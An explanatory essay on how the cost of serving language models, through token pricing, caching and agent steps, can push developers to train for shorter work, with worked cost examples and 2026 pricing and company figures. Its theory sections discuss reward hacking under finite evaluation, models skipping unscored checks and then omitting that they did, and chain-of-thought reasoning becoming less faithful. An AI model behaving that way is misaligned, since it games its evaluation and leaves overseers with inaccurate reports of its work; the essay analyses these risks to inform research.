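# How the cost of running AI models shapes what they are trained to do

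## What an answer costs to serve, and where that cost can enter training

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one piece at a time, what should come next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train a model over some months and then run it for customers. Running the model is called "inference", and what the provider spends on it (chips, electricity, buildings) is the serving cost. This cost grows with the amount of text the model reads and writes, so a provider can save money if its models reason and answer more briefly or take fewer actions to reach a result. Some of these savings are possible without changing the model, but a company can also get them by changing what it trains the model to do, in which case the serving cost could affect how accurate, honest and thorough the model is.

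Providers measure text in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often parts of words. In OpenAI's coding agent, software converts a prompt into a list of integers, each pointing to an entry in the model's vocabulary, and converts the integers that the model produces back into text (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). Customers who build on a model pay per million tokens, at a higher rate for what the model writes (output) than for what it reads (input).

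### Reading, writing and caching

The difference in rates starts with the hardware. A model reads a whole prompt in one parallel pass, but it writes one token at a time and has to run in full for each, as *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) sets out. For every token written, the chip must fetch the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training has set, from memory. Its arithmetic units sit idle in the meantime, according to the hardware review *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). Providers reduce the waste by writing for many users at once, so that one fetch serves a whole batch of requests. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a formula for the simplest case, one chip and short prompts:

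chip-seconds per token = max( p·N / (b·B), 2·N / C )

N is the number of parameters, p the bytes each one occupies, b the number of requests in the batch, B the bytes the chip can fetch per second and C the arithmetic operations it can do per second. The left-hand term is the time spent fetching and the right-hand term the time spent calculating, and the longer of the two determines the time per token. Doubling the batch halves the fetching time per token, but once the terms are equal, a larger batch saves no more time. So a provider with few customers pays more per token than one serving the same model to many. A smaller model reduces both terms.

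The model also stores intermediate results for every token it reads or writes, so that it can refer back to them. Prompt caching keeps those results after a request ends. If the next request opens with exactly the same text, the provider reuses them instead of processing that text again. OpenAI requires the whole prefix to match, so if text near the top of a prompt changes, the model has to process everything after it as new input.

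The launch prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released generally in July 2026, illustrate these differences. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) lists a price of $5 per million ordinary input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. Input that the provider stored for reuse cost 1.25 times the ordinary rate, or $6.25 per million tokens, and later reads of it cost 50 cents per million, a 90% discount from the ordinary rate. OpenAI bills each input token at only one of these three rates. An output token therefore cost six times as much as an ordinary input token and sixty times as much as one read from the cache. OpenAI has kept this pricing structure for its newer models.

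Much of the output never reaches the user. Recent models work towards an answer by writing reasoning tokens, which together form the model's chain of thought. OpenAI hides these tokens from its customers but bills them as output, and a single response can use anything from a few hundred to tens of thousands. Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek also bill reasoning as output, according to a September 2026 survey by the consultancy IntuitionLabs. Suppose a 1,000-token question leads to 4,000 tokens of reasoning and a 400-token answer. At Sol's launch prices, the customer pays half a cent for the input and about 13 cents for the output, and about 12 of those 13 cents are for the reasoning.

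### What a thirty-step task costs

An agent is a model that acts as well as answers. In the loop Bolin describes, the model receives a prompt and either replies or outputs a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The surrounding software, known as the harness, runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the prompt and calls the model again. Each round is called an agent step. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness resends all the instructions, tool descriptions, earlier messages and earlier tool results each time. One user request can trigger hundreds of steps, and the prompt grows with each one.

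The bill for a task is then a sum over its steps:

cost = Σₜ (r·Rₜ + n·Nₜ + o·Oₜ)

At step t, the model re-reads Rₜ cached tokens, reads Nₜ new input tokens and writes Oₜ tokens, at prices r, n and o respectively. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sum but splits new input by whether the harness stores it in the cache.

Suppose an agent running on Sol at launch prices starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each step adds 500 tokens of output (including reasoning) and 1,500 tokens of tool results. The first step stores the initial 20,000 tokens in a cache. Each later step re-reads the cache and adds the 2,000 tokens from the previous step to it. The table shows the bill, rounded to the cent, for thirty steps, for twenty steps, and for thirty steps with every output a third shorter.

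| Run | Cached input | New input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 steps | $0.70 | $0.49 | $0.45 | $1.63 |
| 20 steps | $0.36 | $0.36 | $0.30 | $1.02 |
| 30 steps, outputs a third shorter | $0.66 | $0.46 | $0.30 | $1.42 |

Cutting a third of the steps reduces the bill by 37%, while cutting a third of the writing reduces it by 13%. Both cuts remove 5,000 tokens of output, but dropping a step also removes its tool results and one full re-reading of the history. The second step costs just under 4 cents and the thirtieth about 6.5 cents, and all of the difference comes from having more history to re-read.

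An agent's output also costs more than its listed price, because it becomes part of the history that the model reads at each later step. Tokens written in the first step cost $30 per million to write, $6.25 to store and $0.50 to read at each of 28 later steps, for a total of $50.25 per million.

Caching keeps such runs affordable. Without it, the thirty steps would cost $7.80. Bolin writes that cache hits make the work of running the model grow linearly with the conversation instead of quadratically. That is true of the first reading of each token, but rereading still grows with the square of the number of steps, though at a tenth of the price.

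Re-reading makes up a larger share of real sessions than of the example. *TraceLab* (2026) collects logs from developers using Codex and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *TokTier* (2026) reports that the median Claude Code step in those logs carried 126,180 tokens of cached history and 857 new ones. In *Context Has a Price*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) priced 8,058 sessions from the same two products, with cached input at a tenth of the ordinary rate. Cached input made up 61% of the bill, uncached input 28% and output 11%. At those proportions, shortening every output by a third directly saves about 4%. Park and colleagues found that the cached share rose to 73% in the longest sessions and that, at a similar total length, runs with more tool calls cost between 1.6 and 26 times as much.

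Deleting old material from the history while keeping the steps breaks the prefix, so the provider has to process everything after the deletion again. In an example from Yang and colleagues, removing 1,000 tokens followed by 5,000 more saves money only if at least 45 further requests follow. They also tested a popular method that hides all but the latest ten tool results. It lowered costs by 19% and 25% for two models when cached tokens carried no discount, but raised them by 116% and 87% when cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price. Costs rose partly because the agents took more steps in response to the missing information. An agent trained to write less could also take more steps, and the third row of the table assumes that it does not.

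All of these figures are prices, which are only a proxy for cost. In August 2026 OpenAI cut Sol's input price by 20% and its output price by a third (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol*, 2026). The thirty-step run would now come to about $1.25 for the same tokens. The cut was a promotion, so it may not reflect any change in what OpenAI spends.

The relative prices can also mislead. A cached token skips its first processing, but the chip still has to read its stored results for every new token the model writes. In *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026) modelled the energy this took over one engineer's ten weeks of work with Claude Code. For a typical request, with about 153,000 cached tokens and 389 tokens of output, reading the stored results took an estimated 3.7 watt-hours, and processing the cached tokens from scratch would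 have added 9.3. A cached token therefore used over a quarter of the energy of a fresh one, although its list price is a tenth as much. Nobody has checked these energy estimates against a meter for requests this long, so the ratio is rough.

The form of this cost model matters more than its numbers. If the chip reads the history once per token written, the amount of re-reading depends on output multiplied by context, so shorter outputs reduce it even when the number of steps stays the same. In the worked example, going from thirty steps to twenty cuts that product by 47%, and shortening the outputs by a third cuts it by 37%. Fewer steps still save more, but by a much smaller margin than on the customer's bill. A provider's hardware costs therefore give it more reason to want brief output than its price list suggests.

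### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and reward

A model begins as a set of parameters with arbitrary values. In pretraining, the developer runs it over a large body of text and gradually adjusts the parameters so that it predicts each next token more accurately. The training objective covers only prediction accuracy, not how long the model's answers will be once customers use it. Serving cost can still affect pretraining, because a company that expects heavy use may choose to train a smaller model.

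A pretrained model continues text, and it needs further training to answer questions or carry out tasks well. Developers usually show it examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem, such as a math question or a bug in a program. Automatic tests, another model or a person scores each attempt. The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make what the model did in high-scoring attempts more likely and what it did in low-scoring ones less likely. The developer never has to specify how to solve the problem. This stage can change much of how a model reasons, when it checks its work and when it stops.

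The score is the reward, and training pushes the model towards whatever raises it. If the reward depends only on passing the tests, a passing solution that took 2,000 tokens scores the same as one that took 50,000. The developer can change this by subtracting something for each token (a length penalty) or each tool call (a step penalty). Limiting the length of attempts has a similar effect without an explicit penalty, since an attempt that reaches the limit before producing an answer scores nothing. In each case the model learns a trade-off between effort and success. That trade-off is only as good as the score, because if the tests cannot detect a skipped check, the model can save effort by skipping it without losing any reward for passing.

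### Where a provider can economise

Training is one of several ways to reduce serving costs, and a provider can save a lot without changing it. The least intrusive way is to do the same computation more cheaply. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that rewriting kernels, the low-level programs that run on its chips, contributed to a 20% cut in serving costs. It also reports a gain of more than 15% in token-generation efficiency from speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large one checks them together. These methods are meant to leave the text unchanged, so a user should notice only the speed or the price.

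A provider can also send a request to a smaller model. OpenAI sold GPT-5.6 in three sizes, and at launch the smallest, Luna, cost a fifth as much per token as Sol. The user then gets an answer from a different, usually weaker model, but Sol is unchanged.

Effort settings work within a single model. OpenAI's settings, which it says guide how much the model thinks about a task, run from "none" through "low", "medium" and "high" to "max", though the options vary by model. GPT-5.6 defaults to medium. A model has to learn in training what the settings mean, but a company can later lower a product's default from high to medium without retraining the model, and customers with access to the setting can switch back to high.

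The system prompt, the standing text that a product places ahead of every conversation, also affects cost, as does the rest of the harness. Developers can use the system prompt to request short answers, but a longer prompt costs more because the model processes it again at every step. Park and colleagues ran 100 programming and command-line tasks through two commercial harnesses, Claude Code and Codex, and two bare harnesses of their own, one of which had no system prompt and little more than a command line. Accuracy barely differed, but the commercial harnesses could easily cost twice as much. Changes to the harness alone then cut costs by up to 35%.

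Training for brevity differs from all of these because it changes what the model is optimized for. The result is stored in the model's parameters, so it affects every product that uses the model, at every effort level, and a customer may not be able to reverse it with an instruction. OpenAI says it trains GPT-5.6 for efficiency as well as success. But when a chatbot's answers get shorter, it is hard to tell from outside whether the company retrained the model, lowered the default effort, edited the system prompt or switched to a smaller model, because the user sees much the same thing in each case.

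The idea that serving cost makes models worse rests on three claims, each of which needs its own evidence. The first is that providers have a financial reason to want less output and fewer steps. This depends partly on how they charge, because a provider that bills by the token earns revenue from a long answer, while one that sells a flat monthly subscription only pays for it. The second is that this pressure changes the training objective. A company under severe pressure could respond entirely with better kernels and smaller models, so this claim needs evidence about training itself. The third is that the changed objective makes models worse.

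The last claim, that the changed objective harms quality, could be false even if the other two are true, because some of what models write is waste. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), eight models attempted each of 500 programming problems four times. On a given problem, accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest and then levelled off, and in the expensive runs the models more often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly. A penalty that removed only this repetition would make such an agent cheaper to run and no worse. Experiments are needed to determine whether real penalties are that selective or also remove checks that nobody scores.

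## What theory predicts about training for shorter work

A developer who wants shorter work can build that preference into the reward. Let Q be a model's average score on its training tasks and T the average number of tokens it writes per attempt. With a length penalty, training favours whatever behaviour makes

Q − λ·T

largest. Here λ (lambda) is the amount of score that each token costs. At λ = 0 tokens are free, and the higher λ is, the more a token has to add to the score to be worth writing.

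A developer could instead look for the highest score within an average budget of B tokens per attempt, which leads to the same behaviour. Suppose the best behaviour under the penalty scores Q* and uses T* tokens. For any alternative that scores Q with T tokens, Q* − λT* is at least Q − λT, so Q* is at least Q + λ(T* − T). If the alternative uses no more than T* tokens, the last term is zero or positive, so the alternative cannot score higher than Q*. The best behaviour under the penalty is therefore also the best within a budget of T* tokens. If extra tokens bring diminishing returns, every budget also has a λ that leads to the same behaviour. That λ equals the score that one more token of budget would add, as *CLAUSE* (2025) shows for an agent that searches a graph of facts.

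*LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this equivalence to train math models. The developer sets a budget for the average answer length, and the algorithm raises λ when the average exceeds the budget and lowers it otherwise. In trials, penalizing every token drove the models towards extremely short answers, so the method penalizes only tokens above the budget. A limit on the average still lets individual attempts run far over budget. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) therefore adds a separate limit on how often an agent overspends, which a single cost penalty does not directly control.

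### When a check is worth its tokens

Suppose a model has an answer and can spend 2,000 more tokens checking it. In 5% of cases the check turns a wrong answer into a right one, and it never does the reverse. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The check adds 0.05 to the average score and costs 2,000λ, so training keeps it only if

λ < 0.05 / 2,000 = 0.000025 per token.

This threshold has an equivalent in money. At $30 per million output tokens, the launch price of GPT-5.6 Sol, the check costs 6 cents. It is worth running if 5% of the value of a right answer is more than 6 cents, so a right answer must be worth more than $1.20. A developer who sets λ at 0.000025 is in effect assuming that every right answer is worth $1.20, which is high for a trivia question and far too low for a tax return.

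At the same λ, a model that can tell when it is likely to be wrong would check its answer only on problems where the check has more than a 5% chance of rescuing it. Length penalties work best in this case, because they remove the writing that adds least to the score. The repeated file viewing that Bai and colleagues found in expensive agent runs would be among the first things removed.

A length penalty is more likely to remove a useful check when the grader misses errors. Suppose the grader catches only a fraction d of the errors that the check would fix. The check then adds 0.05d to the score, and the threshold for λ falls to 0.000025d. If the grader catches one error in five, the model keeps the check only if λ is below 0.000005. If the grader catches none, the check adds nothing to the score and any positive λ removes it, because the training algorithm cannot distinguish the check from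 pointless repetition. Without a penalty, the model would get no reward for either learning the check or dropping it, so a habit learned from human examples could survive.

Even a small λ can have a large effect, depending on the training algorithm. In GRPO, the widely used algorithm that Liu and colleagues build on, the model makes several attempts at the same problem. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If every attempt gets full marks, their scores differ only because of length, and λ cancels out in the division. The push towards shorter attempts is then just as strong for a tiny λ as for a large one. A version of GRPO that skips the division avoids this.

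Penalizing only the tokens above a budget changes which checks disappear. An unscored check doesn't affect the score on a short problem that leaves room in the budget, but it lowers the score on a long one. Liu and colleagues limit λ, the penalty per excess token, so that a correct long answer still scores higher than a wrong short one. With their budget of 2,000 tokens and a maximum length of about 4,000, the limit is roughly 0.0005, or twenty times the threshold in the example. A penalty can therefore stay within this limit and still remove a useful check from the longest problems.

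### Strong incentives and unmeasured work

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a similar problem in economics. A worker divides attention among several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. One example is a home renovation. The owner can see whether the contractor finishes on time but cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, the best contract has no bonus for punctuality, even if the contractor does not mind risk, because any bonus would draw all of the contractor's attention to finishing on time.

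In a less extreme case with one measured and one unmeasured task, the best rate of pay for the measured task depends on

B₁ − B₂·C₁₂ / C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are how much the employer gains from a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is how much work on one task raises the cost to the worker of doing more of the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the cost of each extra bit of unmeasured work rises as the worker does more of it. If the tasks compete for attention, C₁₂ is positive and the employer should weaken the incentive. If doing one makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and a stronger incentive helps both.

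In model training, the measured tasks are scoring well and being brief. The developer can count tokens exactly, so it can easily reward brevity strongly. Unlike a worker, whose time is scarce from the start, a model under no length penalty can check its work without lowering its score until it reaches a length limit. The penalty therefore creates the competition between scored and unscored work.

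*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applied the multitask model to reward design. In its example, a designer wants a robot to fetch coffee without harming anyone in the break room, but may reward it only for fetching the coffee. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, turned the idea into a theorem. They assume that an AI system divides a fixed amount of effort among many aspects of quality and that the evaluation covers only some of them. If the evaluation influences the system's behaviour at all, the system puts less effort into the unevaluated aspects than the designer would choose.

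Wang and Huang also argue that tools widen the gap, because each pair of tools that interact adds something new to evaluate. If every pair interacts, ten tools give at least 55 aspects of quality and twenty give at least 210. An evaluator that can cover five aspects per tool would then cover at most 91% of them with ten tools and 48% with twenty. If they are right, the gap should be wider for agents than for chatbots, because agents use more tools.

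The theorem partly assumes its conclusion, since effort on one aspect of quality can never help another in this model. It also shows only that ungraded work gets too little effort. Whether a tighter budget hurts that work most depends on how returns diminish. Suppose e units of effort produce ln(1 + e) of quality in both graded and ungraded work, and training weights graded work three times as heavily. With 10 units, the best split is 8 for graded work and 2 for ungraded. With 6 units it is 5 and 1, so ungraded work falls by half and graded work by three-eighths. With 2 units, ungraded work gets none. But if quality is ln(e), so that dropping either kind of work would be disastrous, both shrink in the same proportion. The prediction is therefore strongest for work that a model can skip altogether, such as a final check.

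Thoroughness should then suffer most where grading is weakest. A hidden test may catch a bug in a program, but a grader who reads a long research report is unlikely to open every source. The effect on honesty is less direct. "I did not run the tests" takes about ten tokens, which at λ = 0.000025 lowers the score by only 0.00025, so the penalty alone gives little reason to leave it out. The greater risk is that a model skips the tests to save tokens and then doesn't say so, because the grader prefers answers that sound complete. Faithfulness is more at risk, because a sentence in the chain of thought that states the real reason for an answer, but does not help the model reach it, adds to the token penalty without improving the answer.

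A direct test would train copies of one model with the same length penalty and vary only how many errors the grader catches. The copies trained with a weaker grader should lose more of their checks. If they don't, the theory is wrong about what causes the loss. The theory would also fail if training for brevity regularly left ungraded work no worse than before. This could happen if graded and ungraded work are complements. For example, a good plan might both shorten a task and prevent mistakes that nobody grades.

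The prediction could also fail because of generalisation. The theory treats each decision to check as separate, but the same parameters produce all of a model's behaviour. A model that learns to check its math, where checking is worthwhile, might also check its research reports, where it isn't. Or it might learn to stop early on reports and then do the same in math. The theory doesn't predict which effect would be larger.

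Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis suggests two remedies. One is to weaken the incentive on what is easy to measure, which here means lowering λ. The other is to put the easily measured tasks in one job and the remaining tasks in another. For example, a developer could train one model to write briefly and a second, with no length penalty, to check its work.

### Who pays for a long answer

A flat-fee or free service only loses money on a longer answer, while a per-token seller profits from it if the price is above cost. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a per-token seller. A provider can answer a set of questions in a short mode, with 70% accuracy at a cost of 25 cents, or a long mode, with 90% accuracy at a cost of $1. It charges 25% more than its cost, and users value each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents. Short mode gives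 users a net benefit of about $1.09 and the provider a profit of 6 cents. Long mode gives users 55 cents and the provider 25 cents. The provider chooses long mode because it earns more and users still won't leave, since its only rival offers them a net benefit of at most 38 cents. The combined benefit to users and the provider falls from $1.15 to 80 cents. In experiments with open models, the same kind of incentive made the market up to 19% less efficient than it could be.

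The result assumes that profit rises with computation, but under a flat fee it falls. If the same provider collected 50 cents per question in either mode, it would make a profit of 25 cents in short mode and lose 50 cents in long mode. Short mode is better overall in this example, but the provider would have the same reason to choose it even if long mode's extra accuracy were worth far more than it cost, unless enough customers left.

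A seller can also charge for tokens that add nothing to the answer. In *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) point out that the same text can be split into different numbers of tokens. A model might write "Damascus" as two tokens while the provider reports four and charges more for the same word. Charging by the character would remove the incentive to do this. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) describes two further risks, extra hidden reasoning and, in agent services, extra model calls. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) proposes an audit that users could run from outside to detect inflated output. These arguments establish a motive for overcharging, though false reports in particular require no change in training. They also show that sellers can have a financial incentive to favour longer output.

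That pressure has limits. Customers compare what a finished task costs, so a model that needs fewer tokens can attract more customers or command a higher price per token. Very long answers also cost more per token to produce. *SnowballCost* (Feng, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) models the time to write L tokens as cL + dL², where the second term comes from re-reading a growing history. Revenue grows only in proportion to L, so each additional token loses money beyond some length, and the whole answer loses money beyond twice that length. For a small open model writing 128,000 tokens, the measured time was 24% above what a straight line fitted to short outputs predicts. At ordinary lengths, this effect gives a per-token seller little reason to want brevity.

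A shortage of chips gives a provider that charges by the token a stronger reason to train for shorter answers. Suppose it can generate a million tokens a minute and has more requests than it can handle. It can serve 1,000 requests of 1,000 tokens or 500 requests of 2,000 tokens for the same revenue, but the longer answers leave 500 customers waiting. A flat-fee provider short of chips has the same problem, in addition to its usual reason to save on computing. Many companies sell one model both by subscription and by the token, so they have to train it with both sets of incentives in mind.

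Falling costs could weaken the pressure to train models for shorter work. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls five- to tenfold a year. If the 2,000-token check became ten times cheaper, it would pay for itself on answers worth 12 cents. But Epoch AI accepts that much of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from models using longer outputs productively. If customers move to harder tasks as the old ones get cheaper, the total bill may not shrink.

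### Smaller models trained on more data

Expected use can change pretraining as well, before any length penalty applies. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind worked out how to get the best model from a fixed amount of training compute. Their answer, which researchers call the Chinchilla rule, comes to about 20 training tokens per parameter, and it leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, work they first presented in 2023, added that cost. They hold the model's quality fixed and choose the number of parameters N and training tokens D that minimise

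6·N·D + 2·N·D_inf

D_inf is the number of tokens the model will read and write over its lifetime. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and inference takes about two. When a developer expects a larger D_inf, each parameter adds more to the model's lifetime cost, so it becomes more economical to train a smaller model on more data.

For example, a developer might want the quality of a 13-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expect two trillion tokens of use. Training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer would add about 0.7×10²² operations in training but save about 2.4×10²² in use, reducing the total by 17%. The case for a smaller model trained for longer is stronger in dollars, because chips do far less useful arithmetic per second when writing output than during training. For the same two trillion tokens, a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model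 needs only 1.3% more operations than the most compute-efficient alternative but costs 36% more than the cheapest one.

Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models to test the idea and found that quality kept improving up to 10,000 training tokens per parameter, though more slowly than the older formulas predict. Meta trained its smallest Llama 2 model this way, on two trillion tokens, or about 286 per parameter. According to MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, AI companies consistently train smaller models on more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends because this makes inference cheaper. Serving cost therefore affects pretraining, but the theory predicts no harm from this because it compares models of equal quality, at least as far as prediction error captures quality.

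Reasoning models greatly increase the forecast of use. In *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), reasoning tokens account for a median of 94.7% of the cost of runs with reasoning turned on, so a forecast based on visible answers would miss most of that cost. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) counts all the output tokens of each task and the growing amount of computation needed to refer back to earlier ones, and *Kinetics* (2025) also counts memory access.

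Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, extend the choice of model size and training data to models that make several attempts at each problem. For the same inference budget, a model half the size can make twice as many attempts. They found that this shifts the best choice towards much smaller models trained on much more data. On a word-prediction test, a model with 37 million parameters solved 49.9% of problems, against 27.3% for a Chinchilla-style model with 455 million. All of the models had under a billion parameters, and the researchers varied the number of attempts rather than the length of reasoning. They counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right, which helps a user only if something can pick out the right one.

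The cost of inference depends on model size multiplied by answer length, so cutting either by a third saves the same amount. After one cut, the other saves less, so switching to a smaller model should leave a company with less reason to train for short answers. This would not hold if small models had to write much more to solve the same problems, but *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds little sign of that in one model family. The length of correct solutions grew with problem size, and the rate of growth depended only weakly on the number of parameters.

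### Other reasons to train for brevity

A company that penalises length may be trying to reduce users' waiting time rather than its own serving costs. *Small RL Controller, Large Language Model* (2026) separates waiting time from computation by penalising both the number of answers a model samples and the number of rounds it takes to sample them. Ten answers sampled in parallel cost about as much as ten sampled in sequence but arrive much sooner.

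Shorter attempts also speed up reinforcement learning, since the model has to write every attempt before the algorithm can score it. Feng and colleagues cite the developers of Kimi k1.5, a Chinese reasoning model, on the need to stop long attempts from monopolising compute. Liu and colleagues also mention training time and memory, and add that verbosity makes a model worse to use.

The remaining motive for penalizing length is to correct a bias in the reward. Developers often train on the judgments of human raters, or on a model that imitates them, and Wang and Huang note that such scores tend to rise with length. If the developer values conciseness, training on these scores produces padding. Suppose raters give an extra 0.02 points per 100 tokens, whatever those tokens contain. A penalty of up to 0.0002 per token would make the score more accurate by cancelling some or all of that bias.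 Only a larger penalty would, on balance, lower the score for length itself.

The developer's motive doesn't change the result in the checking example, because training removes an unscored check whenever extra tokens lower the reward on balance. But the motive does affect which outputs a developer would penalise, so outsiders can look for signs of it there.

| Motive | What the developer would shorten | Evidence that would point to it rather than serving cost |
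|---|---|---|
| Latency | Text that users wait for | The developer accepts more total tokens if the model writes them in parallel, and does not shorten overnight jobs |
| Faster RL runs | The longest training attempts | Developers that publish their models and never serve them use the same penalties |
| Dislike of padding | Visible answers | Hidden reasoning stays long even when it adds little |
| Rater bias | Answers that raters or their imitators score | Tasks with automatic tests carry no penalty, and the penalty elsewhere matches the measured bias |

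If the motive is to reduce serving costs, the penalty should track the provider's spending. It should cover hidden reasoning and overnight jobs, be larger for agent steps that re-read a long history, and change when hardware costs or capacity change. A developer can have several motives at once, and most of them favour shorter reasoning in a chatbot, so shorter reasoning alone can't show which motives the developer had. Records of how the developer chose λ would be better evidence.

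## What prices, company accounts and capacity limits show

In July 2026 Meta began selling access to its AI models, starting with Muse Spark 1.1 at $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, well below rivals' prices. *Meta Sparks A Price War*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compares the model's output price with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. The table adds GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in OpenAI's family, and applies each price to the earlier example of a 2,000-token check that corrects 5% of answers.

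| Model, July 2026 | Output price per million tokens | Cost of the check | The check pays if a right answer is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | $4.25 | 0.85 cents | $0.17 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $6 | 1.2 cents | $0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $25 | 5 cents | $1.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $30 | 6 cents | $1.20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $50 | 10 cents | $2.00 |

If the same check used as many tokens on Fable 5 as on Muse Spark and improved their answers equally, a Fable 5 customer would have to value a right answer almost twelve times as highly as a Muse Spark customer for the check to be worth paying for. In practice, the number of tokens and the improvement would both vary between models.

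### Price per token and cost per task

The model with the lowest price per token can still cost more to use. Muse Spark's output price was 29% below Luna's, but Luna's input price was lower, at $1 per million tokens. Meta charged 15 cents per million tokens for cached input to Muse Spark. Luna's cached input rate would have been 10 cents if OpenAI gave it the same 90% discount as Sol.

At those prices, the earlier example of a 1,000-token question with 4,400 tokens of reasoning and answer costs 2.0 cents on Muse Spark and 2.7 cents on Luna. Luna is cheaper for the thirty-step agent task, which costs about 33 cents there and 37 cents on Muse Spark with the same token counts, because most of the bill is for re-reading the history.

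Measured costs show a similar reversal. According to *Meta Sparks A Price War*, Muse Spark and Luna both scored 51 at high reasoning settings on the Intelligence Index, a set of nine evaluations of economically useful work run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but Muse Spark cost 26 cents per task and Luna 21. If both figures reflect launch prices, Luna was about a fifth cheaper to use despite its higher output price. Luna may have written less, or the tasks may have involved enough reading for its lower input price to outweigh its higher output price. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, also scored 51 and cost more per task than either.

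Coding costs more. Muse Spark cost roughly $1.40 per task on the same firm's Coding Agent Index. That was still among the lowest costs of the agents compared, but it took longer than the others to finish.

Sol's output price was seven times Muse Spark's, so OpenAI could narrow the gap in cost per task by getting Sol to use fewer tokens. This incentive comes from what customers pay, so it would exist even if serving the model cost OpenAI nothing. If a benchmark doesn't score whether a model checks its work, a model that skips checking looks cheaper per task and no worse.

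### Why prices fell in 2026

Meta presented its entry as an attack on its competitors' profits. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called other labs' pricing "very extreme" and said their margins were very high. Meta can also pay for its models with advertising revenue, which companies that depend on subscriptions and token sales cannot do.

Other companies were also competing on cost. Grok 4.5 came out a day before Muse Spark 1.1 with a similar emphasis on low cost per task, and OpenAI opened the GPT-5.6 family to the public on the day of Meta's launch. Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite two weeks later. OpenAI's August promotion then cut Sol's price to $4 for input and $20 for output. The timing suggests competition, but it does not show that Meta's price caused OpenAI's cut.

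Anthropic said that lower prices on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Without these reductions, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%. Nolan suggests that competitors' price cuts may have forced some of them.

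When the price per token falls, customers have less reason to mind long answers. But providers earn less on each token while their costs stay the same, so they have more reason to look for savings.

### What Anthropic spends on serving

The best public evidence on costs comes from the filings for Anthropic's planned share sale. Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to the US securities regulator on October 26 and added third-quarter results in an amendment on November 2. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the exact revenue and operating figures. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) gives the compute and staff figures, and Nolan gives the adjusted margins.

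| Anthropic, 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute as a share of revenue | 48% | 58% |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | just over $2 | $1.72 |
| Staff costs | $1.86 billion | $1.71 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute in the third quarter, almost six times what it spent on staff. Computing was not the only cause of the operating loss, which also includes $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations. The much larger net loss of $23.3 billion is a poor guide to serving costs, because Nolan traces most of it to an accounting charge on convertible notes, which rose in value. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*, instead attributes the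 net loss largely to computing.

The $9.9 billion covers training and research as well as serving. Compute cost $8.9 billion in the first half of the year, and *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts the share used to serve customers at less than a third. That is under $3 billion, compared with the $16.3 billion in revenue that Rijo reports, so serving took less than about 18 cents of each dollar of revenue. The margin in the title of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* would imply 15 cents, if only serving costs are subtracted from revenue.

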